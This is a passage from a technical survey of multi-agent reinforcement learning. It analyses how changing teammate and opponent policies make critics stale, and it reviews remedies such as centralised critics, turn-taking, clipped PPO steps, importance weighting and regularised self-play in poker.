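A simple bound shows how far this value can move. Suppose the other agents change their policies while agent i keeps its own. Let δ, which earlier stood for the temporal-difference error, now be the largest change in the probability of any set of their joint actions in any state. Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, so that returns span at most D/(1 − γ). If M is the largest resulting change in Vᵢ, then

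M ≤ δ D/(1 − γ) + γ M, and therefore M ≤ δ D/(1 − γ)²

The first term on the left-hand inequality's right side comes from the changed odds of the current actions, and γM comes from the changed value of the next state. A centralised critic already knows the current actions, so only the second effect remains:

| Qᵢ(s, a; π′) − Qᵢ(s, a; π) | ≤ γ δ D/(1 − γ)²

For a critic that sees only agent i's own action, the same argument gives a worst-case bound of δ D/(1 − γ)². Seeing the other agents' actions therefore multiplies the bound by γ, a reduction of only 5% at the γ = 0.95 that Lowe and colleagues used.

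The actual change can come close to the bound. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until another agent takes an action that ends the rewards for good. If the other agent never takes that action, the first agent's value is 20 at γ = 0.95. If the other agent starts taking it 1% of the time, the true value of a joint action that doesn't end the rewards falls from 20 to about 17, compared with a maximum fall of 3.8 under the bound.

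In a one-state game with no continuation value, the bound is zero. The critic only has to learn a fixed payoff table, and after that it is never stale. If the agents play the game repeatedly and discount later rounds, the continuation value can change. But as long as they don't condition on past play, it is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the actor's average update.

In games with several states, a centralised critic can still recover faster. In the fork example, when the second agent's sharing falls from 80% to 40%, a centralised critic's estimates for the market, 6 if that agent shares and 1 if it keeps, remain correct. Only its estimate of 5.5 for going left is out of date. If the next target uses the second agent's new policy, it is immediately correct:

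1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1) = 3.7

A critic that doesn't see the second agent's action must first relearn the value of the market from new visits. In longer games, though, bootstrapping carries the correction back one step at a time whether or not the critic sees that action.

### Predicting what the others do now

A centralised critic needs the other agents' current policies to compute its targets, but opponents may not reveal them. Lowe and colleagues had each agent fit a model to the others' observed actions. In the communication task, this worked as well as using the true policies, even though some of the models were quite inaccurate.

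*Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)* (Davies, Tian and Wang, 2020) introduced LeMOL, which models how the opponent changes. It uses a recurrent network to summarise each episode and update a running description of the opponent. The version without access to the opponent's policy uses predicted actions in the critic's target and in the actor's update, where they replace the old actions from the buffer. This closes the gap in MADDPG's fourth step if the predictions are good. In a two-player game where a defender keeps an attacker away from a goal, this version performed about as well as centralised MADDPG over 15 runs. With an untrained opponent model, learning was unstable and performance was poor. LeMOL also needs data from several complete training runs of the opponent, which would be hard to obtain outside a simulator.

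Tian, Kladny and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-agent Actor-Critic with Time Dynamical Opponent Model*, instead assume that the other agents keep improving. After each round of learning, they adjust their model of the other agents slightly, in the direction that would raise those agents' estimated values. This model supplies the next actions in the critic's target. Tian and colleagues report more accurate predictions and more stable training than with two earlier opponent-modelling methods. The approach requires access to the other agents' rewards, which is a strong assumption when the agents' interests only partly agree.

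Even with better predictions of the next joint action, the rest of the target can still be out of date. The critic still has to estimate the return after that action, so the bound above still applies.

### Do centralised critics help the actor?

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether the extra information improves the actor's updates at all. They studied teams with a shared reward and actors that use the usual log-probability gradient. Suppose both kinds of critic have converged. Given agent i's history hᵢ and action aᵢ, the decentralised value is then the average of the centralised one over everything agent i can't see:

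Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

The gradient of log πᵢ depends only on hᵢ and aᵢ, so both critics give the same average update. The centralised critic's updates have at least as much variance as the decentralised critic's, because each one uses a value for what the other agents happened to see and do, while the decentralised critic averages over these possibilities.

In one example, two agents prepare breakfast. The first chooses cereal or pickles, and the second chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk is worth 3, pickles with vodka is worth 1, and the other combinations are worth 0. If the second agent chooses each drink with equal probability, a decentralised critic always values cereal at 1.5, while a centralised critic values it at 3 with milk and 0 with vodka.

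An example from Lowe and colleagues makes the difference larger. N agents each choose 0 or 1 at even odds and receive a reward only if all choose 1. They show that a policy gradient from a single sample points in the right direction with probability 0.5^N, and suggest that a centralised critic helps. For the log-probability update it doesn't, because the exact centralised value of a joint action in this game is just the reward. With ten agents, the probability remains about 0.1%. COMA's baseline raises it to (N + 1) × 0.5^N, or 1.1%. With converged decentralised critics it is 1 − 0.5^N, or 99.9%, because every agent that chooses 1 gets a small push in the right direction. (MADDPG's own actor update follows the critic's slope, so this calculation doesn't cover it.)

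But a decentralised critic can only learn that average from many earlier rounds, and the average goes out of date when the other agents change. A centralised critic leaves the averaging to the actor, and this averaging is noisier but can use current actions. Lyu and colleagues' theorems assume that the critics have converged, which removes this trade-off. In their discussion, they say that both types of critic have partly obsolete values, and they expect centralised critics to learn more stably and with less bias in teams of moderate size.

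Their experiments compared the two, with 20 runs per method in most tasks. Performance was similar in most tasks, including StarCraft, but centralised critics did worse in several others. In one, two agents should listen for a tiger before opening a door together, but those with a centralised critic learned to open an agreed door straight away. In another, agents had to catch a moving target at the same moment, and centralised critics fell behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12. The experiments measured returns, not the critics' tracking error, so they can't show which critic was less stale.

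Neither kind solved coordination problems where independent learners get stuck. In the Climb Game, two agents receive a reward of 11 if both choose the first action, but −30 if one of them chooses the second instead. When both act at random, the first action averages −6.3 and the third averages 3.7. Both kinds of learner settled on the third action, for a reward of 5. The centralised critic can estimate the reward of 11 correctly, but the actor's update still weights that outcome by how often the partner chooses the first action.

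The main evidence in favour of centralised critics is Foerster and colleagues' earlier StarCraft results. Foerster and colleagues gave their centralised critics the full state of the game, while Lyu and colleagues limited both centralised and decentralised critics to the agents' own histories and noted that this might explain part of the difference in results. A centralised critic may be worth having for its access to state hidden from the agents, even when including the other agents' actions adds little.

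### Cycling with informed critics

Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024), in *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept MADDPG's critics and changed how the parameters move. Their main method, lookahead, saves a snapshot of every agent's actor and critic, runs k ordinary updates, and then pulls all the parameters part of the way back:

z ← z_old + λ (z − z_old)

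Here z stands for all the parameters together and λ lies between 0 and 1. If the updates carry play through an angle φ around a circle, the new point lies on a straight line between two points of the circle, and its distance from the centre shrinks by a factor of

√( 1 − 2λ(1 − λ)(1 − cos φ) )

After a quarter turn with λ = ½, this is about 0.71. All agents must take the step together. The method can nest several levels of snapshots, with the outer ones updating less often.

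Sidahmed and Chavdarova trained agents on matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors for 60,000 episodes, with ten runs per method. MADDPG and MATD3, a variant with two critics per agent, both eventually moved away from equilibrium when trained with Adam, the usual optimiser. With lookahead, both ended up close to equilibrium. Extragradient, which takes a trial step and then applies the gradient found there to the original point, improved only slightly on the baseline. Rewards were a poor guide to how close the agents were to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the ordinary MADDPG agents' rewards levelled off because the agents kept tying on a few actions, a pattern that a better opponent could have exploited.

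So critics that see every action don't prevent instability even in games with fixed payoffs, but the experiment doesn't show that the game alone caused the instability. The actors used old opponent actions from the buffer, and each player saw its opponent's previous move, so continuation values could also have contributed. Lookahead also changes the critics and slows learning overall.

The evidence from larger tasks is weaker. In predator-prey, predators trained with lookahead scored 7.4 against ordinary prey, compared with 3.0 for ordinary predators, over five runs. In the target-hiding task, Sidahmed and Chavdarova take an adversary win rate of 50% as the sign of equilibrium. The rate was 45% for the baseline and 53% for lookahead, but the standard deviations of 16 and 11 points are larger than the difference between those rates.

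### A critic that diverged on fixed data

Value estimates can also diverge when no opponent is changing. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained critics on a fixed set of expert recordings from a simulated two-agent robot task. One design gave each agent a separate critic, another added up the agents' values, and a third combined them with a non-linear mixing network. The estimates stayed bounded in the first two designs but grew exponentially in every run with the mixing network.

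Lee and colleagues trace this to the way the mixing network passes errors from one estimate to the next. In a simplified version of their analysis, each update multiplies the error by

1 − 2α(1 − γJ)

where α is the critic's step size and J measures how strongly the mixed value responds to the individual ones. If γJ is above 1, errors grow. With γJ = 1.1 and α = 0.01, they grow by 0.2% per update, or nearly 500 million-fold over 10,000 updates. Large values then produce large actor updates, which can feed the errors back into the critic.

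The remedy subtracts the average value in each batch from both the estimate and the target, then divides the results by the typical spread. The correct solution stays the same, but the updates become smaller when the values are large. This kept the mixing critic's estimates stable, whereas rescaling only the actor's update slowed their growth but didn't stop it.

The study only partly controls for stale values. The data never changed, but the critic's targets used actions from policies that were still learning, so the true values could still move. However, the separate and additive critics had the same problem and stayed bounded, which suggests that the mixing network was the cause.

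The study also compared critics across 24 combinations of learning methods and continuous-control tasks, and the stabilised mixing critic came first or second in 17. Fully centralised critics, which take every agent's actions directly as input, as MADDPG's do, were competitive in some combinations but less consistent. These agents learned from recordings, so the ranking may not hold when agents learn by playing together.

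Exploding values in multi-agent training are therefore weak evidence of a stale critic. A first check is to freeze every policy, including those that supply the targets, and keep training the critic. If its estimates still diverge, the problem is in the critic or its optimiser, and slowing the other agents is unlikely to fix it. If the estimates settle but errors return once the agents resume learning, the critic's lag behind the changing policies is a more likely cause. If the critic stays accurate but play still cycles, the next check in a MADDPG-type learner is to replace the other agents' buffered actions with current ones in the actor's update. If the cycling continues, it probably comes from the game and the actors' update rule.

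## Cooperative teams: taking turns, unequal speeds and smaller steps

A centralised critic adjusts to changes in the other agents after they happen. Another approach limits the changes themselves by having teammates take turns, learn at different speeds or take smaller steps. Most of this work concerns teams that share one reward, whose members can follow a schedule set before training.

### All at once or one at a time

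Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the timing of updates decides whether a team converges. Three agents estimate a random number x with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observes x plus its own noise, which has variance 0.5, and reports its observation multiplied by a gain K. The team wants the average of the three reports to be close to x. The first agent's best gain is

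K₁ = 2 − ⅔ (K₂ + K₃)

and the same rule holds for the others. At the optimum all three gains are 6/7. If the agents start at 0 and all switch to their best responses at once, their gains go to 2, then −0.67, then 2.89, and the distance from the optimum grows by a third each round. If they take turns, the first agent moves to 2, the second to 0.67 and the third to 0.22. In the long run, each round of three turns cuts the distance by about 46%.

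There is no critic here because every agent knows its exact best response. Simultaneous updates fail because each agent corrects the whole team's error as if the others would not move. Smaller steps also solve this. If all three agents start with equal gains and move only halfway to their best responses, the distance shrinks by a factor of six each round. With N agents each moving a fraction β of the way, the team converges if β is below 6/(2N + 1), which is 0.29 for ten agents and 0.11 for 27.

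Taking turns has a more general guarantee. Nekoei and colleagues prove that the team's return converges if agents take turns switching to an exact best response, because no switch can lower the return they share. No single agent can improve the resulting joint policy by changing its own part, but that policy may still be poor, as in the Climb Game. Li and Jia (2021), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for an actor-critic method with value tables. One agent changes its policy per round, using a critic that has converged for the current policies, and the new joint policy is at least as good as the old one in every state.

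Taking turns slows training. In a team of ten, each policy changes in only a tenth of the rounds, so giving every agent as many updates as before takes up to ten times as many episodes. Taking turns also doesn't keep critics current by itself. By an agent's next turn, its nine teammates have changed their policies, and its critic has to adjust to those changes before its actor is updated.

### One fast learner among slow ones

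Nekoei and colleagues propose a compromise, multi-timescale learning, in which all agents learn simultaneously, one at a fast rate and the rest at a slow one. After a fixed number of training steps, called the switching period, the fast rate passes to the next agent. The method becomes ordinary independent learning when the two rates are equal, and turn-taking when the slow rate is zero. If the rates never switch, the same agent always learns faster than the others, similar to the fixed separation Daskalakis and colleagues used in zero-sum games.

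They applied the schedule to independent Q-learning and to independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent runs PPO on its own observations. The 12 tasks had between two and ten agents and came from four sets: the two-dimensional particle world used for MADDPG, a grid where agents collect food together, a robot warehouse, and StarCraft battles. The scores below are scaled within each task to run from 0 to 1.

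| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 0.363 | 0.464 |
| Multi-timescale Q-learning | 0.404 | 0.507 |
| IPPO | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Multi-timescale PPO | 0.599 | 0.714 |

The PPO version gained most on a ten-agent StarCraft map, two small warehouse tasks and the task where a speaker directs a listener. It tied with IPPO on a chasing task and the larger warehouse. The Q-learning version tied with its baseline on one StarCraft map, and both Q-learning methods scored almost nothing on two of the three warehouse tasks. Pure turn-taking sometimes beat independent Q-learning but did worse than the multi-timescale version in almost every task.

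The multi-timescale methods had a tuning advantage because, on most tasks, they could choose from 210 settings, combining 42 pairs of unequal learning rates with five switching periods, while the baselines could choose from only seven learning rates. When Nekoei and colleagues gave both Q-learning methods 50 tuning trials, the multi-timescale version did better on seven of ten tasks. They also repeated three high-variance tasks with 25 runs each, and the scores rose from 0.42 to 0.48 in food collection, from 57.4 to 64.0 in the chasing task and from 0.124 to 0.141 in a warehouse. They call all three gains statistically significant, but if the reported margins are standard errors, as in their charts, the warehouse gain is smaller than one standard error of the difference.

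It's also unclear whether the gains came from more accurate critics. In the PPO version, a slow agent's actor and critic both slow down, so its critic may fall further behind the fast teammate. Maheshwari and colleagues' condition for potential games instead requires every actor to learn slowly relative to every critic. For teams of three or more, the search also allowed one slow agent among fast ones, the opposite of the original idea. A useful control would have all agents switch between fast and slow together. If that helped just as much, the benefit would come from varying the learning rate rather than from protecting one learner from the others.

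### Updating in sequence on the same data

Agents can also take turns within a single batch of data. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) use an example with two agents to show why the order matters. The agents draw their actions from normal distributions with means −0.25 and 0.25 and variance 1. The team's reward is the product of the two actions, so its expected value is −0.0625. Each agent may move its mean by up to 1.

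The first agent gains by raising its mean, since the second's is positive, and the second gains by lowering its own. If both take the full step at once, the means become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to −0.56. If the first agent moves first, the second can respond to a mean of 0.75 by raising its own to 1.25, and the reward rises to 0.94. Simultaneous steps lower the reward in this example only when they are longer than 0.5, so limiting each step to 0.5 would also have prevented the loss.

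Kuba and colleagues' method rests on splitting up the advantage of a joint action, which is how much better that action is than the team's average play. Write Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ) for the expected return when the first m agents take these actions and the rest follow their policies. Agent m's share is

Aₘ = Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ) − Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

The agents' shares add up exactly to the joint advantage, whatever the order of the agents. If each agent in turn finds an improvement given what the earlier agents have done, the team improves.

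The practical algorithm, HATRPO, needs one joint critic and works as follows:

1. All agents play with their current policies, and the critic estimates the advantage Â(s, a) of each joint action in the batch.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in random order, and the first agent updates its policy within a limit on how far it may move.
3. Before each later agent updates, the algorithm multiplies each advantage by the product, over the teammates that have already moved, of
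 πⱼ,new(aⱼ | s) / πⱼ,old(aⱼ | s)

In the shared-reward version of matching pennies, heads is worth nothing to the second player when the first player plays heads half the time. Suppose the first player then raises its chance of heads to 60%. The old data still contain equal numbers of heads and tails from the first player, but the weights are 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, so heads is now worth 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 to the second player. This is the correct value, and the team didn't have to play any new rounds.

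The weights can become noisy in large teams. If every ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the combined weight for the last of ten agents could be anywhere from 0.13 to 5.2.

The limit in step 2 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ that grows roughly with the square of small changes. Write Lₘ for agent m's estimated gain and KLₘ for its largest divergence in any state. The guarantee is

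J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σₘ (Lₘ − C KLₘ), C = 4γ max|A| / (1 − γ)²

Each agent can make its own term zero by keeping its policy unchanged, so with exact advantages the team's return never falls. If the agents update in a random order, every policy that the sequence keeps coming close to is a Nash equilibrium. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends these guarantees to a wider family of update rules. But for γ = 0.99 and advantages up to 1, C is 39,600, which would allow only tiny steps. HATRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the average divergence, and a simpler variant, HAPPO, uses PPO's clipping. Both use estimated advantages, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover either.

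The reweighting corrects only for changes in teammates' actions at the current timestep. The advantages still contain continuation values from before any agent updated its policy, and HATRPO relies on its step-size limit to keep the resulting error small. *Order Matters* (2023) introduces A2PO, which also corrects the value targets for teammates that have already updated. The paper's analysis gives HAPPO a tighter worst-case bound than multi-agent PPO, and gives A2PO the tightest if the errors left by its correction are small enough.

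Kuba and colleagues' methods, HATRPO and HAPPO, tied with multi-agent PPO on three StarCraft maps, where every method reached a 100% win rate. They did better on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots with a separate agent for each group of joints, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. But the PPO agents shared one set of parameters, while the HATRPO and HAPPO agents each had their own. Kuba and colleagues prove that sharing can greatly reduce the team's reward when half the agents must do one thing and half another. In their ten-agent example, the best shared policy gets 0.2% of the reward possible with separate policies. The MuJoCo results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from updating in sequence.

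### Smaller steps for larger teams

PPO trains on each batch several times and limits how far the policy moves. For each action it computes the ratio u of the action's new probability to its old one, and maximises

min( u A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip removes any benefit from pushing the ratio beyond 1 ± ε. IPPO applies the clip to each agent separately. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) does the same, but its critic takes the state of the whole game as input.

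Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, asked when such agents can improve even though all of them change at once. They measure each agent's step by its total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. Let α be the sum of the agents' steps, averaged over states, ξ the largest possible size of an advantage, and Uⱼ the estimated gain from agent j's update. Their bound is

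J(new) − J(old) ≥ [ Σⱼ Uⱼ − 2Nγξα / (1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

They conclude that the agents improve together if α is small enough. But the bound as printed doesn't support this. The gains total at most 2ξα, so the penalty is at least Nγ/(1 − γ) times as large as the gains, or at least 495 times for five agents and γ = 0.99. Reducing α shrinks the gains and the penalty by the same factor, so the bound can guarantee improvement only if γ is below 1/(N + 1).

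The conclusion itself seems sound, because the single-agent theorem applied to the joint policy gives a penalty of

4γξα² / (1 − γ)²

with α now the sum of the agents' largest steps in any state. This penalty shrinks with the square of the steps. The theorem uses the gain from the joint change, which independent agents don't calculate, but the difference between that and the sum of their separate gains also shrinks with the square of the steps.

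To keep the sum of the steps below a limit B, Sun and colleagues limit each of N agents to B/N. This rule is sufficient but can be stricter than necessary. KL divergences of independent policies add up, and each grows with the square of its step, so dividing a KL limit equally among the agents shrinks each agent's step only as 1/√N. The table shows the largest change in an action's probability when the joint policy may change by at most 0.2. The last column assumes two actions with nearly equal probabilities.

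| Agents | Equal shares of total variation | Equal shares of KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.063 |
| 27 | 0.007 | 0.038 |

A limit of 0.2 is already far looser than the theory allows. At γ = 0.99, even the most favourable update is guaranteed to bring improvement only if the steps sum to less than about 0.005.

Smaller steps also keep critics' value estimates from going as far out of date. Under the earlier bound for centralised critics, the amount by which one agent's values can go out of date grows in proportion to the change in its teammates' joint behaviour. In a team of N agents, if each teammate's step is at most ε, that change is at most (N − 1)ε. To keep the bound fixed as the team grows, ε must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/(N − 1).

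Sun and colleagues tested several clipping ranges (ε) in StarCraft. With ε = 0.1, returns rose steadily on four maps, but with 0.5 and 1.0 learning soon stalled, especially in battles with 10 or 27 agents. They recommend values such as 0.03 to 0.08 for teams of that size. With 5 and 8 agents, a value of 0.01 could make the steps too small to improve the policy much. Clipping limits the ratios only loosely. Some exceeded 1.2 with ε = 0.1, and some reached 1.6 with ε = 0.3. In the two largest battles, clipping the product of all agents' ratios worked better than clipping each ratio separately, which suggests that dividing the allowed change equally among agents may leave some of it unused.

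*Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (Shek, Shi and Tokekar, 2025) divides HATRPO's KL allowance unequally among agents in two ways. HATRPO-G repeatedly picks the agent with the largest estimated gain per unit of divergence, while HATRPO-W gives larger shares to agents with larger estimated gains. With the same total allowance as ordinary HATRPO, HATRPO-G improved final performance by 25.2% and HATRPO-W by 22.5%, but HATRPO-G had a 39% larger standard deviation. The tests included small games and MuJoCo robots, with five runs per method on the robots.

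However, the formula for HATRPO-W measures an agent's potential gain by its average advantage under its existing policy, and that average is zero by definition when the advantages are exact. The shares would then depend on estimation errors, unless the code calculates something different from the printed formula.

### When the data are old

A team that updates slowly can still train on stale data if it keeps a large replay buffer. In the fork example, half the data in the buffer came from before the second agent cut its sharing from 80% to 40%, so the critic estimated the market's value at 4 instead of 3.

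One remedy is to tag each stored experience with its place in training. Foerster and colleagues proposed this in 2017 for independent Q-learning, using a "fingerprint" of the training iteration and the exploration rate at that time. The value estimator takes the tag as an input, so it can learn, for example, a value of 5 for the early data and 3 for the recent data instead of averaging them. It still has to extrapolate a little from slightly older tags to estimate values at the current iteration. Nekoei and colleagues describe the method's StarCraft results as promising.

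Importance weighting corrects the old samples by giving each one a weight equal to the probability of its actions under the current policies divided by their probability when the agents took them. In the fork example, the old samples in which the second agent shared get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and those in which it kept get 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimate falls to the correct value of 3, but rare samples with large weights make it noisy. Li and Jia use this kind of correction in a team whose members keep their policies private and exchange information only with their neighbours.

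MA-Trace, which Zawalski and co-workers introduced in 2021, reduces the noise by capping the weights in the critic's targets. With a cap of 1, the weight of 3 falls to 1, and the mixed buffer gives the market a value of 3.5. This is still too high, but going left is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, so the agent correctly prefers going right, which is worth 4.5. MA-Trace was designed for training spread over many machines, where data arrive a few updates late. Zawalski and co-workers proved a convergence result for its value updates and reported high performance across the StarCraft benchmark, with the best results at the time on some maps.

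If the policies have changed very little, a correction may not be worth making. In *Semi-On-Policy Training for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Vasilev, Gupta and colleagues (2021) keep only the most recent episodes and train on all of them without reweighting. After each update, a new episode replaces the oldest. With 32 episodes in memory, the average episode is about 16 updates old and the oldest is 31. On StarCraft, this considerably improved two actor-critic methods, which then matched or beat leading value-based methods on a range of maps. They also proposed a version that discards episodes collected under a policy too different from the current one, but did not test it because the simple version was generally stable.

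Even with reweighted or recent data, the critic may need several batches to catch up, and until then its targets can still be biased.

### How far plain PPO gets

The main evidence against the need for special schedules comes from IPPO and MAPPO, whose agents all update at once without correcting for teammates' updates. According to Sun and colleagues, both outperformed earlier leading methods, including MADDPG and the value-based method QMIX. Kuba and colleagues note that, with shared parameters, both win every battle on most StarCraft maps. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on four maps, IPPO did about as well as MAPPO, so a centralised critic added little. They suggest that limiting the size of policy steps may matter more than how the critic is trained.

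These results don't show that stale values are harmless, because PPO already reduces staleness by training on recent data and clipping its updates. The studies also didn't measure the critics' errors. Most of the evidence comes from StarCraft, which Kuba and colleagues consider too easy to reveal differences between the better methods.

Nekoei and colleagues note that methods with centralised training do better than independent learners on some other tasks, namely the speaker-listener task, the warehouse and the harder StarCraft maps. Their multi-timescale PPO closed 58% of the gap between IPPO and the best centralised actor-critic on the StarCraft tasks, 30% in food collection, 19% in the warehouse and 16% in the particle world. Part of the remaining gap may have little to do with non-stationarity, because centralised critics also receive information hidden from individual agents.

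## Poker and hidden-information board games

Cooperative agents trained with plain PPO often do well without any special mechanism for handling changes in one another's policies. For years, many researchers expected such methods to fail in games like poker, where players have opposing interests and each knows something the other doesn't.

### Why hidden information calls for mixed strategies

A made-up betting game shows the difficulty. Each player puts one chip in the pot, and the first player draws a card that is strong or weak with equal probability. A first player with a strong card must bet another chip, while one with a weak card can either bluff by making the same bet or give up and lose one chip. The second player sees the bet but not the card, and can fold and lose one chip or call. Calling loses two chips against a strong card and wins two against a weak one.

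If the second player could see the card, it would call only when the card was weak, and the first player would never bluff. With the card hidden, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the first player never bluffs, the second should always fold, which gives the first a reason to always bluff. The second should then always call, which gives the first a reason to stop bluffing. At the Nash equilibrium, the first player bluffs a third of the time when its card is weak, and the second calls two thirds of bets. Naive self-play, in which each player improves against the other's current policy, can cycle around this equilibrium, as it does in matching pennies.

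Hidden information also gives a critic another way to go stale. Let s be what a player knows and h a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = Σₕ P(h | s) Q(h, a)

Srinivasan and colleagues show that the probabilities P(h | s) depend on how the opponent played earlier. In the betting game, calling is worth −1 when the first player bluffs with a third of its weak cards, but 0 when it bluffs with all of them, because the bet is then weaker evidence of a strong card. The second player sees the same bet in both cases and makes the last decision, so the change doesn't come from the continuation value or the opponent's next action. A centralised critic that sees the first player's card would value calling at −2 against a strong card and 2 against a weak one, however often the first player bluffs. The actor would learn the new odds from fresh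 games.

### Poker with 128 critic updates per actor update

In 2018, Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether actor-critic agents could learn poker from their own games, without a model of the rules or of their opponents. They used Kuhn poker, where each player gets one card and can bet a single chip, and Leduc poker, which has two betting rounds with a shared card revealed between them.

Their basic update, called QPG, uses a critic that estimates action values and averages over every action the player could have taken:

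Σₐ ∇π(a | s) [ q(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s) q(s, b) ]

A second version, RPG, multiplies this update by the number of actions that look better than average, so the two updates are identical when there are only two actions, as in Kuhn poker. A third version, RMPG, keeps only the terms for better-than-average actions.

Srinivasan and colleagues updated the critic many times before each actor update. They tried between 16 and 512 critic updates, with several batch sizes, and found that 128 updates with a batch size of 4 worked best in every game. They wanted an accurate estimate before changing the policy because returns in poker are noisy. Extra updates should also reduce the critic's lag, but the search didn't include one critic update per actor update, so it can't show how much they helped.

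In two-player Leduc poker, QPG, RPG and RMPG all approached equilibrium much faster than A2C, although RMPG levelled off. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), the main baseline, improved faster at first, but the actor-critic methods were comparable in the long run. Distance from equilibrium was measured as the total that players could gain by switching to best responses, using NFSP's average policy but the actor-critic agents' current policies. QPG and RPG also eventually scored higher than NFSP against fixed poker programs.

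Stale values probably don't explain A2C's weaker results. Like the new methods, A2C received repeated critic updates, and episodes were short enough to use complete returns without bootstrapping. Its critic was therefore only a baseline, so stale estimates would add noise but no bias. The new methods did better even though they relied on the critic for the whole update, which made them more vulnerable to stale values. Averaging over all actions probably helped them by reducing noise.

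Srinivasan and colleagues also published two theorems that seemed to guarantee that average play converges in two-player zero-sum games with exact values. The theorems bounded each player's regret over K iterations by a term of order √K, so average regret would approach zero as K grew. The corrected versions add a term of order K. They no longer guarantee convergence, because regret can never grow faster than order K.

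The mistake in the proofs concerns how regrets are weighted. In the first theorem, the update controls a sum of regrets at each state, weighted by the probability that the player's own policy reaches that state. Suppose the regret is −1 in one iteration when the player always reaches the state, and +1 in each of ten iterations when the player reaches it 10% of the time. The weighted sum is zero, but the unweighted regret is 9. The second theorem uses different weights but has the same problem. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to repair the proofs and instead found a counterexample, though they don't know how often such sequences occur in practice.

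### Training against past policies

An agent can avoid chasing its latest opponent by training against a mixture of earlier ones. NFSP does this by adapting fictitious play to neural networks. Each agent trains one network by Q-learning to approximate a best response to the opponent's average policy, and a second network to imitate its own past best responses. The second network supplies the average policy, which the agent plays 90% of the time under the usual settings. This network trains on an even sample of the whole history, so the average changes more and more slowly.

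Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keeps a population of past policies. It plays them against one another to fill a payoff table, finds a Nash equilibrium of that table, and trains a new policy against the resulting mixture. It then adds the new policy to the population and repeats. The opponents stay fixed during each round of training, so the learner's value estimates have time to adjust to them.

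The drawback is that each round requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, and the method may need many rounds. Even with exact best responses, fictitious play can be slow. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran 512 iterations on a small board game called abrupt Dark Hex. Exploitability, which measures how much a worst-case opponent can win, was 0.19 for fictitious play and 0.001 for CFR+. CFR+ is a version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard family of methods for games small enough to store in tables. CFR reduces regret separately at each information state, which is everything a player knows when it has to act.

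### Pulling the policy towards a reference

The other family of remedies keeps self-play but adds a pull towards a reference policy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method called magnetic mirror descent (MMD). At each information state, the next policy is

πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of E[ q(a) ] − τ KL(π, μ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

with a drawn from π. The first term favours actions with high estimated values. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy μ, called the magnet, with strength τ. The third limits how far one update can move the policy, and a smaller η means smaller steps. With a uniform magnet, the second term acts as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random.

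Matching pennies shows why the pull matters. With exact values, a uniform magnet and play near even odds, each update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by

√(1 + η²) / (1 + τη)

Without the pull, this factor is always above 1, so play spirals outward. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 27% per revolution.

The pull also counteracts the effect of a lagging critic. In the small-step limit, this actor behaves like the earlier one that moved gradually towards a softmax response, with rate τη. If the critic's step size is α and the actor is much slower than the critic, the earlier convergence condition becomes roughly η < ατ, so a stronger pull allows a faster actor for the same critic. With τ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, η must stay below about 0.001.

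The drawback is that play settles at a quantal response equilibrium, a softened equilibrium like the one individual Q-learning reaches. In the betting game with a uniform magnet and τ = 0.1, the first player bluffs with about 37% of its weak cards instead of 33%, and the second calls about 68% of bets instead of 67%. A perfect opponent that played each seat half the time would gain about 0.013 chips per hand. Sokota and colleagues proved that MMD converges quickly to such equilibria and found it competitive with CFR in games small enough to store strategies in tables.

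Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) puts the penalty in the rewards and periodically resets the reference policy to the current policy. Holeček and Lisý (2026) explain in *NashDreamer* that the solutions of the resulting sequence of regularised games converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, whereas MMD with a fixed magnet generally keeps some error. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses PPO with another variant, which pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own parameters.

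### Seven algorithms in five games

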